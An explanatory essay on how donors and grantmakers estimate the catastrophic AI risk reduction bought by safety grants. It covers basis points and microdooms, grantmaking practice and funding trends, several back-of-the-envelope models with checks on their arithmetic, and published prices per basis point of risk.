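# Estimating how much catastrophic risk an AI safety grant removes

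## Basis points of risk and how AI safety money is granted

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, policy work, and programmes that train people for both. Philanthropists fund much of it through grants, and a donor choosing between two organisations would like to know how much less likely a catastrophe would become if each received, say, $10 million.

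Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, put almost the same question to an online forum for people who try to give where it does the most good. He wanted estimates such as that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by 2035 "by 0.01-0.1%". He accepted that such numbers would be rough but thought donors would still find them useful.

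### The units

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the probability of any disaster on a global scale, including disasters that humanity would survive. Authors draw the line in different places. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could do severe or even irreversible harm to people worldwide, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. The claim that a grant removes a given amount of catastrophic risk in this sense is much weaker than the same claim about existential risk, because much of the removed probability may belong to disasters from which people would recover.

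The reductions are small, so estimators usually state them in basis points, a finance term for hundredths of a percentage point. Some prefer a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe; 100 microdooms make one basis point. Suppose a grant lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9%. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which is 10 basis points or 1,000 microdooms. The relative reduction is 0.1 divided by 20, or 0.5% of the original risk.

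| Change in the probability | Basis points | Microdooms | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2% to 1.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 20% to 19.99% | 1 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 20% to 19.9999% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0005% |

A percentage alone doesn't show whether a reduction in risk is absolute or relative. Trazzi's upper figure of 0.1%, read as an absolute change, is 10 basis points. Read as a relative change, it is 2 basis points for someone who starts from a 20% risk, and 0.2 for someone who starts from 2%. Two readers who both start from 2% can therefore differ by a factor of fifty just because they read the percentage differently. Basis points here always mean absolute changes.

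The 20% in the example is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes the grant. What the donor wants to know is the grant's counterfactual effect: the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. The grantee's achievements can be much larger than that. If another funder would have paid for the same project a month later, the first funder has bought a month. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes a case nearer the other extreme in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review of August 2026. Two researchers were leaving a major AI lab, both had other offers, and Brewer thinks that if Coefficient had moved more slowly it would probably never have made the grant that launched their new organisation. (80,000 Hours gives career advice. Coefficient is its main funder, and the review's author used to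 work there.)

To estimate how many basis points of risk $10 million would remove, people usually do a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC), multiplying a few guessed quantities together. Funders make most grants without a BOTEC that goes as far as estimating the change in risk.

### How a grant gets made

Grantmakers find projects, investigate them and recommend where a philanthropist's money should go. Hazell (2026) describes the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, after two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance and policy team. In what he calls passive grantmaking, an applicant sends a proposal and the grantmaker investigates it. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides that some problem lacks an organisation, writes up what the organisation would do and pitches the idea to possible founders, or publishes a request for proposals. According to 80,000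 Hours, a single request might bring in 500 projects. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring.

Much of the information in an investigation comes from the applicant, who has a reason to make the plan look good, so the grantmaker also talks to the applicant's former colleagues and to neutral experts. If the project looks worth funding, the grantmaker then designs the grant. The funder can pay for the whole organisation or for one part of its work, lengthen or shorten the term, or hold back the second half of the money until the grantee meets certain milestones.

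Grantmakers also change what applicants set out to do. Hazell thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was well placed to run a fellowship on practical policy skills, and suggested that it start one. The institute had already considered the idea, but according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and Coefficient's grant were the deciding factors. Anyone estimating how much risk that grant removed would have to judge how likely the institute was to start the fellowship without it, and the institute itself might not know.

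80,000 Hours reports that AI safety funders judge proposals mostly by heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the record of similar grants. They reserve back-of-the-envelope calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress.

The investigator then writes a recommendation and a more senior person approves it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. One of the post's examples is a grant of the size Trazzi asked about. It gives an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation.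 The post doesn't estimate how much risk the institute will remove.

### How much money, and how many people to give it away

80,000 Hours reports that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and that Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately. A September 2026 post by Coefficient gives slightly lower figures, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, perhaps because it counts only commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The post gives the same figure for 2026. In August Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It also recently approved its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution.

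Very few people direct this money. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles are included. He calls this a 20-minute, low-confidence estimate. It dates from March 2026, and Coefficient, at least, has been hiring heavily since then. A billion dollars a year divided among 30 to 60 people comes to between $17 million and $33 million each. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, is quoted by 80,000 Hours as telling prospective recruits to expect to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. People with that workload do not have months to model one grant.

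The amounts may grow a great deal. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a forecast of philanthropic spending by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. According to 80,000 Hours, she forecast $37 billion to $100 billion a year once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. The lower figure equals 10% of the roughly $370 billion that The Next Web reports as her estimate of the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rounds the lower figure to $40 billion and compares it to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

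Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees, though, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below the offering price within days. It also cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $156 billion for all the giving commitments of Anthropic and its people, but notes that this is a possible future value, that nobody has paid it out, and that the founders can revoke their pledges.

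The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, when it promised to give at least $1 billion within the year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) says the money is for life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and an "AI resilience" programme covering model safety, tools for young users and biological threats. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that an earlier $25 billion commitment has no time frame and that the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

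These totals cover every charitable cause, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. Even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding, since five per cent of $37 billion would be about $1.9 billion a year, nearly double what Coefficient plans for 2026. The money may also fail to arrive, which Coefficient Giving warned in July was "quite possible" because so much depends on the valuations of very volatile assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's established donors, including Coefficient's main backer Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of their own wealth tied to AI. If he is right, a crash in AI companies would reduce the money available from both established and new donors.

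### What global health has and AI safety lacks

Donors to global health can look up an answer to the $10 million question. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes estimates of what its recommended charities achieve per dollar, based on trials of the treatments they deliver. AI safety has no such trials and no equivalent evaluator. Michael Dickens, who writes in detail about his own donations, made this point in the first reply to Trazzi's post. He wrote that nobody could produce the sort of figure Trazzi wanted with anything like GiveWell's rigour, and that a very rough estimate would depend on made-up inputs that readers would dispute and that would greatly affect the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

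Other replies gave reasons less related to the arithmetic. Claire Zabel, who used to work at GiveWell and now works on AI safety at Coefficient, pointed out that estimates in this field go out of date. A line of research can gain and lose popularity within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. By contrast, one study that GiveWell relies on took, as she understood it, eight years from start to publication. She also thought fewer small and mid-sized donors would act on the numbers. Austin Chen, of the funding platform Manifund, observed that big funders gain little from publishing their analyses, and that it takes a thick skin to criticise people in such a tight-knit field.

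So the lack of a public evaluator is weak evidence that nobody does these calculations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said in the same discussion that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Manifund later published an analysis of one narrow area, AI safety YouTube channels.

Coefficient has a well-known funding bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, which is easy to misapply. The bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make such a grant, expressed as a multiple of the welfare gained when someone who earns $50,000 a year receives one more dollar. As Coefficient explained when it was called Open Philanthropy, the model is logarithmic, so a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, and a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. A dollar given to someone who lives on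 $500 a year therefore scores 100x. The bar was about 2,000x, the figure in the 80,000 Hours review, until Coefficient lowered it to about 1,000x in July 2026.

The method does not strictly need trials. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an example from Dylan Matthews of Coefficient about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. Matthews calculates that Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the act repealed ten years early, at a 1,000x bar. This implies that early repeal is worth about $170 billion in Coefficient's unit, since 1% of that is 1,000 times $1.7 million. The 1% does not come from a trial, but the calculation is possible because economists can put a price on the extra shipping.

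Coefficient applies this multiplier only to global health and wellbeing, not to AI safety. The 80,000 Hours review says so in a note and argues that a funder whose mission is to help others as much as it can would not make AI safety grants if it thought them much less valuable. That is a fair guess about what Coefficient believes, but not a measured return on any AI safety grant. Scoring such a grant in the same unit would first require putting a value on humanity's survival. That value depends on population ethics and on how many beings will exist in the future, two of the complications that Zabel listed for Trazzi. An estimate in basis points avoids this step because it measures only how much the grant changes the probability of survival.

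## How a grant is converted into a risk estimate

Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction before and after a grant, so an estimator has to estimate the change from smaller guesses. One method starts with the grantee and multiplies the probabilities of each step from its work to preventing a catastrophe. The other starts with the whole field, guesses how much risk everyone in it removes together, and assigns the grantee a share. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, has published an example of each. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) warns that people who make such estimates depart from scientific practice by putting numbers on their own beliefs. They may not convince anyone else, and if they take the method far enough, they may not trust the result themselves.

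### Multiplying along a pathway

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that hopes, among other things, to get people into positions where they can carry out safety strategies. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, went on to lead long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere quickly estimated what getting people into such positions might be worth. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened, so he can multiply them.

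| Step | Sempere's guess | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 12% |
| It happens in Britain | 30% | 3.6% |
| DeepMind is the builder | 90% | 3.24% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | from 50% to 55%, or 5 points | 0.162% |

The product is 16.2 basis points. Sempere reports 8.1 and doesn't explain the difference. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which gives 8.1, but the shift from 50% to 55% already accounts for the starting point. The lower figure would be right if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome only to 52.5%.

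Sempere calls the 5-point shift the key number. He based it mostly on Dafoe's job, describes the method as very crude, and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under 0.5% to more than 5%. With a half-point shift, the chain gives 1.6 basis points. The result also depends on the other steps, and someone who thinks AGI before 2030 is 50% likely gets four times the result. But people publish forecasts of when AGI will arrive, while nobody publishes forecasts of how much one think tank improves the outcome.

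He then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind, and 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect, on which he had changed his mind. He reports 52 basis points for this version, which can't be right. His software converts each range into a skewed distribution, and the averages are about 9%, 25%, 90% and 2.7 points, none higher than the single number it replaced. Their product is a little over 5 basis points, so 52 looks like a misplaced decimal point. A few lines later he gives the estimate as 0.72%, or 72 basis points, which matches neither version.

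Sempere's estimate was a quick illustration, and he says nobody should be surprised if such estimates vary by a factor of ten. They can easily vary that much, because multiplying the steps together compounds the uncertainty in each one. The slips are visible only because he wrote down every input. His own argument for the method is that other people can see each part of an estimate and challenge it.

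Even with correct arithmetic, the chain would leave out most of what GovAI might do. It omits any effect GovAI has on AGI that arrives after 2030 or that an American or Chinese company builds. It also omits the work that people trained by GovAI go on to do elsewhere, which may be GovAI's largest effect. A full estimate would need a separate chain for each way GovAI could affect the risk, including any that increase it.

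The calculation also omits a guess at how much of the organisation's effect would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford University $429,770 in 2018 for research on the global politics of AI, the work that became GovAI. If GovAI would have had nine tenths of its effect without that money, the grant gets credit for 1.6 of the 16.2 basis points.

The experiment in which this sketch appears used a faster method. Six researchers judged the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, and one of the procedures expressed each grant's value relative to a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year lowers existential risk by 3 basis points. A grant that the same participant values at a tenth of that year would then remove an estimated 0.3 basis points. This saves a great deal of work, but if the estimate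 for Christiano's year is wrong, it throws off every grant's estimate by the same factor.

### Dividing up the whole field

Sempere tried the opposite approach for SoGive, the group that commissioned the thresholds piece some years before he posted it. He estimated what the AI safety community has achieved so far and what it has cost.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
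| Existential risk that the community has removed | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |

The cost of removing one basis point of risk is the number of people times the yearly cost per person times the years each worked, divided by the number of basis points they removed. For example, if 1,500 people each worked five years at $100,000 a year and together reduced risk by 0.2 percentage points (20 basis points), their work cost $750 million, or $37.5 million per basis point.

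Removing a basis point of risk costs $315,000 if every input takes its most favourable value, and $10.5 billion if every input takes its least favourable. Sempere's simulation gives a narrower range, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, because the inputs are rarely all at their extremes together. The median is $26.7 million. The mean, about $94 billion, is useless as a guide because it depends almost entirely on simulated cases where the community achieved next to nothing and the cost per basis point was therefore very high. Averaging the basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or one basis point for every $7.4 million. This average is more relevant to a donor who has a fixed sum and wants to remove as much risk as possible.

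Of the four inputs, the risk that the community has removed has by far the widest range and the least support. Sempere set the lower bound at 0.01% because he thought the effect wasn't completely insignificant. For the upper bound, he ruled out 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% as definitely too high and settled on 2%. The headcount is better supported because he started from a published 80,000 Hours estimate of 100 to 800 full-time equivalents in 2022, which he extended upwards to account for growth and for relevant research that goes by other names. SoGive added a note questioning all four inputs. It suspects that the community may have removed more risk, may be smaller and may have worked fewer years than he assumed, each of which would make a basis point of risk reduction cheaper. It also suspects that people may cost more, which would make a basis point more expensive.

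Sempere estimates the effect of the whole field, even when a grant will pay for only a handful of researchers, because that effect is large enough for him to form an intuition about it. To model one researcher directly, he would have to multiply the chance that the person works on an agenda that is even roughly correct by the chance that this work then averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The result would be a tiny fraction, and few people can judge whether one in a million is more plausible than one in a hundred million. An estimator can also choose a size in between, and ask what the field would gain if another 400 similar people joined for a year, or if it had one more research organisation of 30.

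People probably do make fewer absurd errors with quantities they can picture. But Sempere could picture the community's effect and still only place it within a factor of 200, and dividing by headcount doesn't narrow that range. It also credits every member with the average share, though the next recruit may add much less. He partly answers this by pointing to MATS, a selective training programme for safety researchers, which he thinks probably does at least as well per dollar as the community on average.

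### What one more worker adds

A model from 2023 tries to estimate the next recruit's effect directly, in microdooms. Call the present workforce n and the ideal workforce N, and let R be the amount by which the ideal workforce would lower existential risk. R is an absolute reduction, so it can't be larger than the baseline risk. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, the total reduction from n people is

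R × ln n / ln N

This is zero for one person and R for N people. One more worker adds the difference between the total for n + 1 people and the total for n:

R × ln((n + 1) / n) / ln N

For large n, this is almost exactly R / (n × ln N), so doubling the workforce halves the next worker's contribution. The 2023 inputs were R = 20%, n = 350 and N = 100,000, which give just under 50 microdooms per person (the published figure is 49), or about half a basis point. If the field has grown to 1,400 workers in 2026, which is a rough guess, one more contributes about 12 microdooms.

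The estimate depends only weakly on the size of the ideal workforce, the input that seems most arbitrary, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Raising the ideal from 100,000 to ten million people lowers the value of one more worker among 350 only from 50 to 35 microdooms. The estimate is proportional to R, the amount of risk an ideal workforce could remove. If R is only 2 percentage points, with an ideal of 100,000 people, the additional worker is worth 5 microdooms.

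The choice of a logarithm has some support. In an analysis for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns" in areas with many dissimilar problems. When the resources needed to solve those problems range over several orders of magnitude, people solve the ones that need the least first, and each doubling of resources then produces about the same amount of progress. One of his examples is drug development, where spending in the United States has risen exponentially while the cumulative number of approved drugs has risen roughly linearly. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made a similar point about the alignment community, saying that 500 people seem to have a lot more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have.

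Cotton-Barratt also says that the theory stops working at the very start and the end of a field. He cites a study that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones, and a field of 350 people is surely new. Some problems also need a minimum effort before any progress happens. For example, spending $2 million instead of $1 million would not have brought the world appreciably closer to being vaccinated against Covid.

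The shape of the curve turns out to matter a lot. Here are three curves with the same R and N as in the 2023 model:

| Curve | One more worker among 350 | One more among 1,400 | Risk that the first 350 have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 50 microdooms | 12 microdooms | 10.2 points |
| Square root | 17 microdooms | 8 microdooms | 1.2 points |
| Straight line | 2 microdooms | 2 microdooms | 0.07 points |

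The last column is a reason to distrust the logarithmic curve here. The curve implies that 350 people had already achieved half of what 100,000 could, and had cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, five times the top of Sempere's range for the whole community. It also implies that the second person ever to work on AI safety removed 1.2 percentage points of risk. A reader who finds this implausible can lower R or choose another curve, and either change reduces the estimated value of adding one worker to the 350.

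A variant of the 2023 model accounts for differences in talent. It assumes that a workforce of 350 lowers risk by 10 percentage points in total, and that contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of the people account for nine tenths of the effect. The mean contribution is then 286 microdooms, but the median is 31, and more than 90% of people fall below the mean. (The 286 is an average over all 350 people, so it isn't comparable with the 50 for one more worker.) For a grantmaker, this suggests that choosing the right person could matter more than anything in the logarithmic formula. But the variant doesn't help identify that person, and the 90/10 split is also an assumption.

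### A calculator for one career

Every version of the 2023 model led its author to conclude that an additional safety professional removes at least one microdoom. Hazem (2026) reached a far lower estimate in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He wanted to know whether he should go into safety research or start a company and give the profits away. He was in his first year at the University of Pennsylvania, built his calculator with the help of the AI model Claude, and chose inputs he thought a sceptic would accept.

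| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of all research done so far | 5% |
| Working years between graduation and AGI | 3.6 |
| The same years, adjusted for a beginner's low output | 1.7 |
| Research years already done by the field | about 15,000 |
| Allowance for the chance that someone equally good would fill the job | 30% |
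| People at stake, including future generations | about 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 |

The productivity adjustment comes from a study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. Hazem therefore counts a beginner's first two years at 0.3 of the field's average and the next two at 0.7. He gets the 90 billion by assuming 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent.

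By this estimate, one career does as much good as $13.6 million given to GiveWell's charities. Hazem then discounts the value of the donations, because AGI might soon have saved or killed the same children anyway. After this discount, the career equals $18.4 million donated halfway through it, or $5.1 million for each year worked. At $4,000 a life, the undiscounted $13.6 million would save 3,400 lives. Dividing that by 90 billion people gives about 0.04 microdooms, even if every such catastrophe counts as existential.

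Multiplying the inputs in the table gives only about half of the $13.6 million, so the spreadsheet presumably includes something that the post leaves out. In the sceptical variations, when Hazem lowers the 5% per doubling to 3%, the $5.1 million should fall to about $3 million, but he reports $1 million.

A much bigger problem is the 0.75% at the top of the table, which Hazem attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group told him that its published estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem doesn't know where 0.75% came from and thinks he probably failed to check it while Claude was finding sources. He also dated a forecast of AGI's arrival to January 2026 when it was from 2023. He left the article unchanged except for a notice that other numbers are likely to be wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what follows from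 sceptical assumptions. With 25% in place of 0.75%, the estimated effect of a career rises 33-fold, to a little over one microdoom.

Even before the correction, Hazem was least confident about the 5% per doubling. He took the idea from an online forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and he says nobody has measured it. By his account, this assumption almost alone determines whether the field's 1,100 or so researchers lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. He says the figure for the risk of extinction from other causes also has a strong influence and no empirical basis. It changes the number of people at stake, which affects the result in dollars but not in microdooms. The calculator also assumes that safety research can only help, which Michael Dickens called its biggest omission.

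### What $10 million buys in each model

To compare the field-wide models, we assume that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that the whole grant pays for additional researchers. The $10 million buys 100 years of work, which is 20 people for five years each in the logarithmic model and 28 people for 3.6 years each in the calculator.

| Model | Basis points removed by $10 million |
|---|---|
| Community model, median | 0.37 |
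| Community model, ends of the range | 0.008 to 5.6 |
| Logarithmic model, 350 workers | 9.7 |
| Logarithmic model, 1,400 workers | 2.5 |
| Career calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.01 |
| Career calculator, 25% risk | 0.35 |

The corrected calculator and the median of the community model agree closely, but only by luck, since a different guess about the benefit of each doubling would make them differ. The estimates differ mainly because their makers disagree about how much safety work helps. This input appears as a 5-point shift in the GovAI chain, as 0.01% to 2% in the community model, as R in the logarithmic model and as 5% per doubling in the calculator. The remaining inputs, such as salaries, headcounts and career lengths, are easier to check, but getting them right can't make up for a bad guess about this one.

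*The impact you might have working on AI safety* avoids guessing the risk reduction directly by modelling a race between alignment research and AGI. A worker brings forward the date at which researchers know how to align an AGI, which helps if AGI would otherwise have arrived first. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the year around that date. A grant that brings the solution forward by one day then removes about 2.7 basis points of risk. Days are easier to think about than microdooms, but someone still has to guess how many the grant saves. The model's author also calls its assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and doesn't know whether better ones would raise or lower the estimate.

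Economists haven't established how much risk a given amount of spending removes either. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of his scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. But the amount he can justify depends on how effective the spending is, which he needs as an input and which a donor with $10 million is trying to find out.

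## Published prices for a basis point and the questions they answer

A price per basis point lets donors compare projects of any size. Published figures run from about $5 million to $70 billion. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how effective safety work is, but much of it arises because the figures answer different questions in the same unit.

### Worth, match and price

Sempere separates three questions: what it is worth to avoid the risk, how much a donor could pay to reduce it and still do as much good as by giving to global health, and how cheaply anyone can actually buy that reduction.

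With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk means 800,000 expected deaths, about 33,000 of them American. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing the basis point is worth $330 billion to Americans alone. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who cares only about people alive today could pay up to $4 billion for the same reduction before global health became the better buy. Neither calculation estimates what a basis point costs, which depends on the projects available.

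Sempere uses headphones to illustrate the difference between what something is worth and what it costs. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity. He would probably pay $6,000 if he had no other option, but he can get an excellent pair for less than $500. He suspects that people have overvalued projects to protect the long-term future by making the same mistake as someone who pays $6,000 when the cheaper pair is available. A donor choosing between two safety organisations should ask which removes more risk per dollar. The comparison with global health matters only to a donor who might give there instead.

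Views on future generations hugely change the worth of a basis point and the global health match, but not the price of a basis point. One person who counted only the seven billion people then alive, at $5,000 each, got a match of $3.5 billion. In 2021, Sempere counted seven billion people at $5,000 each in every future year, discounted at 5% a year, and got $70 billion. With ten billion people, $10,000 each and a discount rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

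### The figures

In November 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked on an effective altruism forum how much the movement should pay to remove a basis point of existential risk. He and several others gave answers. Earlier that year Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had described the funder's own estimate in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later published a model for comparing projects across causes.

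| Source and date | Dollars per basis point | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion; comfortable at $100 million | Gut feeling about which grants are worth making | At what price should a funder buy? |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $20 billion ($200 trillion per world saved) | Cautious estimate for a very large pandemic programme | What would the last dollar of a huge budget buy? |
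| Reply to Zhang, 2021 | $3.5 billion | Seven billion lives at $5,000 each | What price matches global health? |
| Sempere, lower threshold, posted 2026 | $5.4 million (1.49 million to 13.2 million) | All the available money divided by all the risk | What price should a funder jump at? |
| Sempere, upper threshold, posted 2026 | About $3 billion (400 million to 23 billion) | Largest conceivable human effort divided by a 100% risk | What price should a funder refuse? |
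| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | $133 million to $333 million | Default settings for an imagined AI project | What might one very large project cost? |

Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind it was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity couldn't be postponed. He leaned weakly against paying $1 billion, though he would still have funded research and early work at that price. He started from a project he declined to name. Within a few years, people had changed their minds and decided it was worth funding.

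Other people's guesses were just as informal. One person said $1 billion per basis point. Another imagined the movement losing $2 billion and guessed that the risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13%, which gives $154 million per basis point. A third started at $50 million of well-directed money, then considered the reverse trade, taking $100 million away from organisations working on the long-term future in return for one basis point less risk. They absolutely would not do this, and cut their estimate to $25 million. The same person can evidently give quite different prices as a buyer and as a seller.

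In 2022 Zhang added that his numbers were off the cuff and that he worried about other people building on them. Sempere mentions an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa that builds on them, working backwards from Zhang's estimate to price many other things. A later figure that agrees with Zhang's may be derived from his, so its source is worth checking.

### Why $20 billion and $5.4 million can both be right

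Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb all its money and still do some good, so it looked at research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could take billions. Cotra described the resulting estimate of $20 billion per basis point as conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The estimate was closer to a floor on how much good a very large budget could do. Zhang initially read it as a funding bar and was very confused that it was so far from his own estimates and from what Open Philanthropy seemed to be paying. At $20 billion per basis point, saving the life of someone alive today costs $25,000, five times what GiveWell's charities need. Spending at that price therefore isn't obviously better than spending on global health, and the case for it rests largely on future people.

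Sempere's $5.4 million comes from the opposite direction. He assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk and that the total risk was 7% to 30%. If they could spend all the money and remove all the risk, they would have done what they set out to do. For example, $8 billion spread over 15 percentage points comes to $5.3 million per basis point. A funder who finds a project at that price should take it eagerly, but nothing in the calculation shows that such a project exists. (The threshold also rises as new donors arrive.)

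A funder can accept both figures and still pay $50 million for a basis point. The $20 billion is a cautious guess at what a basis point of risk reduction costs once the better opportunities have gone, and the $5.4 million is how low the price per basis point would have to be for a limited budget to eliminate the risk.

Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point is nearly seven times Sempere's central estimate of the price above which a funder should definitely turn a project down, though it is still inside his interval. He based that threshold on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and takes the risk from 100% to zero. Thirty million people on $60,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion per basis point. If a project costs more than that per basis point, he argues,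 scaling it up wouldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity joined in. He admits that a limit on what civilisation can spend doesn't logically bind a small donor, who might care more about the future than civilisation does. I would treat a price above $3 billion per basis point as a reason to look for something better, which is also how Open Philanthropy seems to have treated its own number.

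### How much a country should spend

Economists have mostly estimated what avoiding the risk is worth. Jones starts from the agencies' figure of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, that would be 5% to 10% of GDP a year. He compares this with Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

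To get from worth to a budget, Jones has to say how much risk the money removes. He writes the risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α sets how fast the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a result Jones gives in his August 2025 slides. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so the assumed price is $1.2 trillion per basis point, about 60 times the price at Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Jones did not base this number on a measurement, and in his simulations the share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates ranges from 0% to 99%.

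With the baseline inputs, the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk is tiny or the money hardly helps. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

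However, the baseline recommendation is inconsistent with Jones's own valuation. He values removing the whole 1% risk at 1.2 years' GDP, so removing the half that money can remove is worth 0.6 years' GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that half. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but to subtract only one year of it from consumption. If it subtracted all ten, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best baseline budget would be zero.

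This doesn't defeat the argument for spending more. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety. That dollar would also pay for itself at a 1% risk if basis points cost a third of what he assumes, and every price in the table above is far lower than that. But the recommended budget ranges from nothing to a large share of GDP depending on an input he had to make up.

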